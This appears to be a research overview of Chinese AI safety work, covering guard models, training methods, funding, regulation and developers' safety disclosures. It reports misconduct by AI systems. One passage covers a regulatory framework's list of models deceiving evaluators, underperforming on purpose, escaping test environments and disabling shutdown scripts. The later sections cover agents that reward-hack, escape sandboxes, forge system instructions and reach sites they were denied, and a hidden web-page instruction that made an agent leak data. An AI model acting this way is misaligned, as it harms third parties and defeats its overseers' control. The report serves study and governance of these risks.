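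3. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or borderline, the fragment is a candidate.
4. Another large model then judges the fragment alone, without guessing what comes next.
5. The first token that fails both checks marks the start of the harmful part, and every later token gets the same label.

The fourth step prevents the common mistake of treating a fragment as harmful because of what is likely to follow it. For example, after a question about bombs, "Here is how you do it" may almost always lead to something harmful, but the text is still harmless at that point. The finished guard also reduces false alarms by waiting until it has flagged two tokens in a row before it acts.

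In about 86% of 813 test replies, the first token the guard flagged fell within the sentence that human annotators had picked. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were harder to monitor, and the guard caught their harmful content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The team trained one set of models to be strict and another to be lenient, then gave this label to texts that the two sets classified differently. Whoever runs the guard can block these texts or let them through.

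This flexibility slightly inflates the published accuracy figures. The report uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For English prompts, the largest version averages 90.0, against 87.0 for the best earlier guard, but that average uses whichever setting, strict or lenient, does better on each test. With either setting fixed throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the earlier guard. For English replies, it still leads with the strict setting alone, averaging about 83.6 against 79.9 for the best competitor. The streaming version scores around two points lower than the one that reads whole replies, a small loss in exchange for being able to intervene early.

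The guard's nine categories include violence, self-harm, leaks of personal information, attempts to trick the model and "politically sensitive topics". Qwen3Guard's technical report defines the last of these as demonstrably false information about matters such as government actions and historical events. On the team's own Chinese test of political content, Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 for prompts, while no other guard scored above 48.3. Because the test used an in-house dataset, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the guard follows the narrow definition or blocks political discussion more broadly. Foreign users can ignore flags in this category, because the guard names the category along with its verdict. None of the categories covers deception by the model or attempts to escape human control.

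A guard can also help to train other models. The team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested the result mainly on harmful prompts:

| Training of Qwen3-4B (without written-out reasoning) | Safe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness, with a penalty for refusals | 86.5% | 5.3% |

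When trained only for safety, the model learned to refuse nearly everything, which is the problem Safe RLHF addressed. With the mixed reward, it learned to answer harmful requests in a harmless way. Asked for a thriller plot in which someone stages a fatal fall, the retrained model wrote about motives and suspense but left out how to stage the fall. When allowed to reason first, it scored 51.2 on a test of graduate-level science, down from 55.9 before the retraining.

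The guards come in three sizes, and all their weights are free to use under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Zhao and colleagues warn that determined attackers may get around the guards by rephrasing, and that the guards' judgements may not suit local laws and customs. The smallest streaming version is noticeably weaker in many languages other than English and Chinese.

Other researchers soon built on the streaming idea. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast whether a reply will turn harmful, based on sample continuations that Qwen3Guard scores. *NExT-Guard* (2026) removes the need to label individual tokens, the most laborious part of Alibaba's method.

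*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks the main model's output after each sentence instead of after each token, because checking every token takes a great deal of computation and often means judging incomplete sentences. The guard reads each sentence while the main model writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The user waits slightly longer but shouldn't see the start of a harmful sentence, which can happen with a guard that reacts only after the harmful words have appeared.

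### Training a model to reason about danger

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) aims to make the main model better at recognising danger, which a guard doesn't do when it blocks a harmful reply. The laboratory wants safety to improve in step with capability. It calls this principle the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress in both would appear on a graph as a 45° line. It built SafeWork-R1 from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles both text and images.

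The laboratory first built three "verifiers", models that grade answers during training. The safety verifier distinguishes six kinds of answer, including useful refusals, answers with a warning, and unnecessary refusals. The value verifier judges whether an answer fits ethical norms. The knowledge verifier penalises lucky guesses, which are correct answers that the model being trained would often not repeat if asked again.

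Training then has four stages:

1. The model learns to reason at length by studying worked examples.
2. Reinforcement learning first improves its general ability, then trains safety, values and general ability together. The laboratory chose this order because models tended to forget their safety training when they went on to harder tasks.
3. The model learns to keep its reasoning short. Reasoning models often write dangerous material while thinking, even if the final answer is safe.
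4. The model learns to search for information and to state how confident it is.

The last stage uses the same kind of adjustable multiplier as Safe RLHF, but to balance accuracy against reliability rather than helpfulness against harm.

The laboratory also added a safeguard that works while the model is answering. At each step, the model generates four possible continuations. Three scoring models rate them for safety, values and knowledge, and a fourth component weights the ratings according to the question. For a dangerous request, safety might have a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. A detailed answer rated 0.2 for safety, 0.5 for values and 0.9 for knowledge would then score 0.30 in total, while a refusal rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.82 and be selected. The safeguard raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8 on the laboratory's own prompts.

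The report's headline figure is an average improvement of 46.54% on safety benchmarks, which is not a gain in percentage points. On the four safety benchmarks in the main results, the average rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, a gain of 25.8 points, or about 41% in relative terms. The headline figure must therefore come from a different selection of results or a different way of averaging.

About half of that gain comes from a single benchmark, SIUO, where the model's score rose from 38.2% to 90.5%. SIUO tests pictures and questions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a photo of a cliff edge and a request for fun poses. This skill is useful, but the average makes the improvement look broader than it was. Results on values were also mixed. The model did much better on FLAMES, the laboratory's own benchmark, but its score fell from 75.7 to 70.9 on one part of a moral reasoning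 test.

The model's general abilities also improved, by an average of 13.45% on seven benchmarks. The laboratory takes this as evidence that safety and capability can grow together. The result shows that a developer can improve both in one training programme. But part of that programme was aimed at general ability, so a comparison with the original model can't show whether the safety training itself helped, hurt or made no difference to general ability. Testing that would require a second model with the same general training and no safety training.

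The method also depends heavily on its verifiers, since a model trained to score well with a grader will learn the grader's mistakes. The safety verifier was right in 93% of cases on one public test but only 89% on SIUO, where the original Qwen model, used as a judge, was right in 98%.

The published report gives the training algorithms, formulas and many of the settings. The laboratory also applied the same method to three other models, including one from the DeepSeek family. To use it, other developers would need plenty of data and either their own verifiers or access to the laboratory's. The laboratory relied on American models for some of its data, using GPT-4o to write moral dilemmas and Gemini 2.0 to write answers for human annotators to label.

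### How benchmarks turn answers into scores

FLAMES is a benchmark of adversarial questions in Chinese, with a scoring model that grades each answer. The percentages reported in *SafeWork-R1* count only answers graded 3, "completely harmless", so a slightly flawed answer lowers the score as much as a dangerous one. This rule helps to explain why the original Qwen model got only 39.1% and why leading American models did no better. SafeWork-R1 reached 65.3%, but the same laboratory made the benchmark and the model, so an outside test with different questions would be stronger evidence.

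The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance worked with researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences on *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks. It includes autonomous agents and catastrophic risks, so its range is much wider than that of Safe RLHF's 14 categories or Qwen3Guard's nine, which mainly concern what a chatbot might say.

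A single total score can mislead when a benchmark covers such a wide range of harms. If a benchmark had 950 questions on everyday harms and 50 on catastrophic ones, a model that handled all of the first group safely and none of the second would score 95%. Anyone using a broad benchmark to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release should look at the score for each category, especially the smallest and most serious ones.

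OpenCompass, Shanghai AI Laboratory's platform for comparing models, can't make up for a weak benchmark, because a test with easy questions will give reassuring results on any platform.

### Strong and weak subjects

Chinese researchers are strongest in the training methods and filters that make a chatbot's answers safer. Alignment was already the most popular area in Concordia AI's 2024 count, and Safe RLHF, Qwen3Guard and SafeWork-R1 are all examples of this work. The work is practical, and researchers often release the code or weights. It also helps Chinese developers follow rules that require them to control what their chatbots say. Chinese researchers are also strong in safety for models that handle images and in building benchmarks, although many of the benchmarks come from the same institutions that train the models.

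Unlike the other research, the work on elasticity is about why a whole family of methods fails. It is also among the Chinese results most directly relevant to open-weight models. A convincing fix for this failure would probably help the field more than another improvement in benchmark scores.

Concordia AI's count included little Chinese interpretability research for 2024, partly because many teams worked on models too small to qualify. That explanation is weaker now. *SafeWork-R1* measured at each step how closely the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model matched a safe final answer. The match jumped at certain words, such as "avoid" and "remember".

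The SafeWork-R1 analysis is a small part of a paper about training, and it shows only that the signals and the words occur together. To show that the signals cause safer behaviour, researchers would have to change them and see whether the answers change too. Chinese teams now study the internal workings of large models, but this analysis and the papers in Concordia AI's newsletters don't show whether interpretability has caught up with alignment as a share of the research. A new count of papers by subject, using the same rules as in 2024, could show whether it has.

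The more important gap is in work on loss of control. Chinese groups had begun studying subjects such as deception by 2025, but the most developed methods still judge text. A guard model like Qwen3Guard can stop a chatbot from explaining how to break into a computer. It is much less suited to an agent that copies files, changes permissions and opens a network connection, because each command looks ordinary on its own and the danger comes from the sequence.

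## What pays for the research and what steers it

Lack of money may be one reason Chinese research on loss of control trails the work on safer chatbot answers. In October 2026 ChinaTalk argued that AI safety in China is held back more by a lack of resources than by a lack of concern, and that independent work has "basically no money". This argument is about organisations independent of both the state and AI developers. State institutions and companies pay for safety research, but they have more say over its subjects.

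### Why private donors give so little

Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable research field. None does, and ChinaTalk attributes this largely to two laws from 2016.

The Charity Law followed years of rapid growth and corruption scandals among Chinese charities. It clarified their legal status and tax treatment, but also made them register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 places charity work under Communist Party leadership. The government wanted private money for schools, health and poverty relief, without creating an independent source of influence over policy. A donor would therefore probably find it much harder to fund a group that tests Chinese models and publicly criticises their makers than to support a medical school.

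The other law covers foreign nonprofits, and ChinaTalk suspects that it matters more for AI safety. Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home within a few years. Foreign donors who pay for independent safety research in the West therefore can't simply do the same in China.

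ChinaTalk's figures show how far the two countries differ:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of billionaires | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| Charitable donations in 2023 | $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share given by individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share given by companies | 77% | 7% |

American billionaires have about four times as much wealth as Chinese billionaires, but American charities receive about 27 times as much money as Chinese ones. A ChinaTalk author estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

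The two laws can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese donors already fund research. Around 10% of donations in 2023, or about $2 billion, went to science. If 1% of that had gone to AI safety, the field would have received about $20 million. Donors mostly prefer causes with an established reputation, such as health (37% of donations) and education (25%). People also told ChinaTalk that fear of corruption put them off giving at all. Changing the law would probably help less than ChinaTalk suggests unless some wealthy donors also became interested in AI safety.

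### What the state and the market pay for

The state is the main funder of safety research because there are so few private donors, but within state institutions safety competes with other work for resources. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the state committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over eighteen months. That money is for building companies, and safety researchers can get some of it only by showing that their work helps the industry.

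The state-affiliated think tank CAICT argues in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, that industry can grow sustainably only if safety is built into the cycle in which innovation and wider use drive each other. This argument is useful for justifying a safety budget, but it favours problems that Chinese companies already have over those that may arise with much more capable models.

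ChinaTalk argues that this arrangement gives researchers less freedom. A young researcher in the West can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading developer considers important. Some ideas that are now fairly mainstream in AI safety sounded like science fiction in 2019, and researchers could pursue them because they didn't need official approval. State institutions are more hierarchical and give more weight to credentials, so a researcher with an unusual idea has to persuade senior people first.

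Companies that sell safety services fill part of the gap. Their market exists because a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, from March 2026, the filing includes a safety assessment of over 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and a large set of questions that the model must answer or refuse correctly. Companies had made more than 6,000 filings by then.

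Sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, offer to prepare the filing documents for a generative AI service for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to finish them in 15 working days, before about four months of official review, and to refund the fee if the application failed. Many local governments require a successful filing for subsidies that can reach millions of yuan, so a start-up may treat the fee as an investment.

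More specialised companies sell actual testing. RealAI offers test attacks on a client's model, content filtering and monitoring after launch. Its services also cover interpretability and loss-of-control scenarios. BotSmart's services include tests of "ideological alignment". Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell similar services, often as extensions of their cybersecurity products.

It is hard to say how much of this money reaches frontier safety. BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast, with good reason. Even if 6,000 filings had each cost the top Taobao price, the total would be 480 million yuan, about half of one percent of BotSmart's figure for 2024. BotSmart's growth rate of 22.3% a year would also bring the market to only about 199 billion yuan by 2028. The 89 billion presumably includes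 a lot of ordinary cybersecurity.

Clients also pay for tests of what regulators ask about. ChinaTalk found that regulators rarely ask about misalignment or misuse in weapons development, and that leading Chinese companies' weak results on tests for these risks had drawn little response. RealAI may be able to test for loss of control, but a client that needs only a filing has no reason to buy that test.

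### Few jobs for people who want to work on safety

ChinaTalk's author met talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. For most of them it remained closer to a hobby, because others expected them to get a "real" job eventually. The openings for a graduate are roughly these:

- **A PhD** on a safety subject, usually with little funding.
- **A post at a state-backed institution**, where safety may be only part of the job.
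- **A job at a company**, either one that sells safety services or a developer with its own safety staff. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路*, a report on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, quotes a senior expert on agent safety at Alibaba.
- **A post at an independent organisation**, of which there are very few. Concordia AI, one of the best known, announced in spring 2026 that it would take on seven people over the coming months.

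Standards bodies offer few additional careers. The chair and vice-chairs of the national working group on AI safety standards all have posts at other institutions, and, according to ChinaTalk, such bodies have few positions.

Despite the shortage of jobs, Concordia AI's monthly count of papers rose steeply after 2023. Independent organisations had almost no money during that time, so university groups and company teams can evidently produce papers without them. The lack of independent funding probably does more damage after the PhD, when someone who has spent four years studying deception in AI models has to find an employer who wants that knowledge. Many will move to capabilities or content filtering, and the field will lose the people who would have trained the next researchers.

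### Whether chip controls leave less for safety

Some Chinese interlocutors blame American export controls on advanced chips for part of the shortage. They argue that developers who can buy fewer chips have less computing power left for testing. Thorough safety work can need a lot of computing power. Researchers may have to run an agent through long tasks hundreds of times to test it, often using a second model to judge the results. They may also have to train the same model twice to find out how a training method affects safety.

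Developers still choose how to divide their chips when export controls reduce the supply. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 1% of them, or 100, for safety. If the controls cut its supply to 5,000, it can still use 100 chips for safety by raising the share to 2%. That would take only 50 of the 4,950 chips otherwise available for other work. Keeping the share at 1% would halve its safety work, and that would be the company's choice, though made under pressure from the controls.

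This reply seems right for large developers, since most evaluations need far less computing power than training a leading model. It is weaker for university groups, which may have no larger budget to draw on. Scarcity can also reduce risk by leaving fewer models to test. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that a company may postpone or scale back training when computing costs exceed its funding. But companies that must show growth to get funding have a reason to release products faster, which leaves less time for testing.

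The Chinese standards body TC260 treats the supply of chips as a safety issue. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists export controls by "individual countries" among the risks to AI supply chains, because they could cut off chips, software and services. This isn't evidence that safety teams would get extra chips if the United States lifted the controls.

### Which rules are binding

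State priorities reach researchers through laws, policies, standards and official advice, and these differ greatly in force.

| Document | Force | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | Binding | Companies that offer AI services to the public |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Universities, research institutes and companies |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy document | Developers and users of agents |
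| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Everyone who develops, runs or uses AI |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once adopted; still a draft | Developers of agents |

The Interim Measures apply when a company provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Zhao explains that some duties come before launch, such as security assessment and filing, and others continue afterwards, such as controlling content and labelling AI output. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service. A developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use may therefore avoid most of the duties, and it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a public service.

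This rule strongly influences research topics. Every company that launches a chatbot needs filters, test questions and a model that refuses correctly, which creates steady demand for the methods Chinese researchers are already best at. As Zhao describes them, the Interim Measures create no similar demand for a way to detect deception during training.

The ethics measures affect research more directly. Under rules that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued in April 2026, universities, institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. Concordia AI notes that an earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", an exception the final version dropped. Some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. If a team plans to train a deceptive model, a committee could ask how the team will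 contain it, or could only check a form. How closely committees examine projects will depend largely on the supporting standards for reviewers.

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it wrote the document with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is the third version in three years, and it covers several risks that are central to frontier safety:

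- **Deceiving evaluators.** Models may hide their real abilities or perform worse on purpose when they detect a test.
- **Escaping test environments.** Models have exploited weaknesses in a test environment to get past its barriers and break into real systems outside.
- **Resisting shutdown.** Some models have changed or disabled the script that was meant to stop them, so that they could finish a task.
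- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

The framework calls for developers to check safety during training, as Zhao notes, but it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to enter a laboratory and check. It also states that promoting innovation and development is the first priority.

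Guidance can still affect what companies do. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, even though companies have no legal duty to follow it. He said companies that follow it may gain customers' trust. Researchers can also more easily defend studying a risk that appears in the framework, because it is harder to dismiss as a purely foreign worry.

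### From a named risk to a product: the case of agents

Agent safety is an example of how official attention turns into research. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent can act on a wrong answer. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis of the May 2026 policy, gives the example of a customer service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because it has permission to.

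OpenClaw, an agent that people can install themselves, spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and the authorities first responded with warnings. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In March the national cyber emergency centre described how hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew over a million views on one social network.

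The standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March, and in April it made agent safety one of its six priorities for the year. The other five were security grades for AI applications, assessments of how mature an organisation's AI security is, human-like interactive services, guardrails, and data protection. A 90-page TC260 report then identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report mainly covered near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

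In May, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says the rules require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Mondaq's analysis calls the same text a policy document, so it is best read as a statement of what regulators will expect. The Reuters report also says China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

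The advice has become fairly concrete. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares the agent appendix in Framework 3.0 to how a company manages its staff. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should cancel the agent's credentials when the agent is retired. Under these rules, the customer service agent could not have issued refunds, or would have needed a person's approval for each one.

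**Tests developed alongside the standards.** CAICT had already added tests of agents, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February. In its first results of the year, which covered agents that run on users' own devices, many agents had trouble refusing unsafe tasks.

Tools for making AI agents safer are already available. Shanghai AI Laboratory built AgentDoG, a guard model that examines an agent's sequence of actions and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. This addresses the weakness of guards that judge only text. The laboratory released AgentDoG in three sizes, along with a benchmark of 500 human-checked agent interactions. Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that responds when something goes wrong. It detects the incident, guides the agent through containing the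 damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. In their tests, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The stages overlapped considerably, and several tools appeared before the standards they might help meet, perhaps partly because the same institutions take part in more than one stage. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, for example, both develop tests and help lead the TC260 working group, so they can see early which subjects will matter to regulators.

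TC260's priorities are harder to link to research grants than to products. Concordia AI describes a "flood" of papers on agent security in the months after OpenClaw spread. Working on one of TC260's priorities would probably help a team that applies for state funding, but researchers also had other reasons to study agents, including OpenClaw's popularity and similar work abroad.

### How seriously officials take loss of control

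China's official language on AI risk has become stronger each year. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces it from 2024, when the first framework said only that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The 2026 version cites cases that industry sources say have already happened. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and on 1 September a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration warned about models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

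CAICT, by contrast, proposed in a November 2025 report to set priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Concordia AI reports that CAICT gave loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence "medium-low priority" because it rated the harm as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology as immature. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries received medium priority because they were less severe but much more likely.

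The ranking is nearly a year old, and the events of 2026 matter under CAICT's criteria. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has since got past the barriers of a test environment too. Such incidents make at least the milder forms of loss of control look more likely and the technology more mature, so CAICT should probably rank those forms higher if it repeats the exercise. The incidents are weaker evidence about the case it actually ranked, a self-aware general intelligence that permanently escapes human control.

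That difference explains much of the apparent contradiction. Chinese officials are preparing rules for agents that exceed their permissions, damage data or attack other systems. They mention the more extreme scenario in frameworks and speeches, but they have produced far fewer binding rules or published tests for it. CAICT's broader benchmark may not change this soon. Concordia AI found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and CAICT has narrowed its scope before. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's April 2024 benchmark included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination.

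China still has stronger mechanisms for controlling content than for addressing frontier risks. Before launching a chatbot, companies must show that it handles political questions correctly. CAICT itself observed that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

Some official concern is more about foreign AI than Chinese AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Such concern is more likely to lead to funding for cyber defence than for alignment. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but doesn't accept that its own progress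 is the problem.

A few industry leaders think the risk will feel more real once Chinese models improve. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks". Waiting until then is a poor basis for planning research, because methods for testing and containing a model take time to develop, and a developer needs them before the dangerous model exists.

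The mandatory standard on agents will be better evidence of priorities than speeches. If it requires only identities, permissions and records of what an agent did, it will mostly support ordinary security engineering. If it also requires developers to test whether an agent resists shutdown or behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, every company that sells agents in China will need such tests, and the research behind them will need funding.

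### What a national AI law could require of research

Three groups of legal scholars have drafted versions of a general AI law, which China doesn't yet have. They differ most, as far as safety research is concerned, in how specific the duties of developers would be:

- **Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.** The group's outline for version 4.0 of its model law asks developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life, and to take technical measures against catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. The duties would extend to agents.
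- **China University of Political Science and Law.** Its scholars call for technical safety standards for frontier AI, systems for early warning and emergency response, and accountability for extreme risks.
- **Nanjing University.** The 13-page draft sets general duties for developers, providers and users, and leaves the details to later regulations.

The first approach would help research the most. Developers legally required to assess catastrophic risk would need evaluations before release and probably during training, so demand for evaluations would no longer depend on whether a company launches a public service. Zhou Hui, who leads the first group, would go further and let the central government suspend the development of a high-risk technology under strict conditions. To use that power sensibly, officials would need a way to measure when a model has become too dangerous, which is an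 unsolved research problem.

Legal scholars at Tongji University propose a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models and track how they spread. The centre could give researchers steady work on a subject that is especially important in China, where many leading models have open weights.

None of this is close to becoming law. The government first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but its later legislative plans were vaguer. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified law for now, though in August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Until a law passes, safety researchers will depend on standards and regulators to create demand for their work, and the mandatory agent standard is likely to arrive first.

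## What Chinese developers test and disclose

Until China adopts a mandatory standard, its developers largely decide for themselves how much to tell the public about the safety of their models. They file test questions and assessments with regulators but don't have to publish them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who heads an AI governance institute, says that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reporting to the government.

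### How many releases come with safety results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6%.

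Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each one appeared, its licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards (short documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

A result counted if it gave a figure or a substantive conclusion about a specific model. It could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. A general claim that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count.

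| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for that model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but apparently no qualifying result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows were calculated by subtraction. The 13 releases in the third row presumably came with general claims of the kind SemiAnalysis excluded. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because people have already downloaded the weights by the time a late result appears.

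Companies may have run tests on the other 96.4% and kept the results private, so the 3.6% figure doesn't show how much testing they do. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document about its training that it carries out safety evaluations and test attacks. That may well be true, but a reader can't connect the claim to any particular model.

Counting variants separately also inflates the total number of releases. SemiAnalysis did not apply one version's result to other versions of the same model, so a developer that released a model in eight sizes and thoroughly tested the largest would be counted as having tested only one release in eight. Companies divide and name their variants differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank them on safety. Excluding research models would change the share much less. It would rise only to 4.2% even if all 31 results were for product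 models.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States, so its review can't show how far Chinese companies are behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but a count by the same rules would also include the small and experimental models that American companies release.

SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more worrying than the percentage. The number of variants can't explain it, because a single flagship model with such tests would have changed it.

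Concordia AI's 2026 survey gives a higher figure, but it counted companies, whereas SemiAnalysis counted models. According to The Korea Times, the survey found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside at least one release over the past year. A company that released 40 models and published results with one of them would count fully towards the five, but its rate by SemiAnalysis's measure would be 2.5%. Five such releases, one from each company, would be enough to produce Concordia AI's figure, and SemiAnalysis found nine with results by launch. The two groups of companies and the periods also differ somewhat. The figures are compatible if about half of the leading developers sometimes publish safety results, but do so for very few of their models.

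The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, put no Chinese company in the top three of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies. Its reviewers credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, and commended several practices that Chinese rules require, including content labels and incident reporting. They also found that disclosures across the industry, including those of the leading American companies, neglected important risks, and that companies' external reviewers were not truly independent.

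Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey for the institute's 2026 report, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied largely on public material, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would probably get a lower grade than it deserves.

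### What technical reports say about agents

Developers make some of their frankest disclosures in the technical reports that explain how they built a model. Many of these disclosures concern reward hacking, which occurs when an AI system gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and used points to measure its progress. The agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race.

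Reward hacking becomes more serious when an agent can use a computer network. Alex Colville, an analyst at ASPI, examined what Chinese developers had admitted in their 2026 papers:

- **DeepSeek** gave the most detail. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the developers had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.
- **Xiaomi and Z.ai** reported that agents used the network access available in their sandboxes (closed test environments) to look for answers outside the test.
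- **Moonshot** wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, because more capable agents explore more aggressively. It did not mention agents looking for answers outside the sandbox.
- **MiniMax** was open about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but did not say whether its models had tried to leave a sandbox.

Alibaba went further in September 2026 and compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, though Qwen3.8 tried too. The test did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Because Alibaba was judging a competitor, the ranking needs an independent check, but its admission about its own model is fairly convincing.

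None of the papers reports that a model broke through a properly configured sandbox or caused a security incident at another organisation, and Colville found no evidence of either from outside evaluators. In August, Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to selected websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. This shows that K3 will use an opening it finds, but it is much weaker evidence than a break-out from a closed environment would be.

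Other developers can use these reports to check their own training for the same behaviour. The reports are less useful for learning about accidents, because each company chooses what to include. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The incident reporting that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised may therefore help Chinese regulators but give others little information. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose incidents publicly either. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but later withdrew it.

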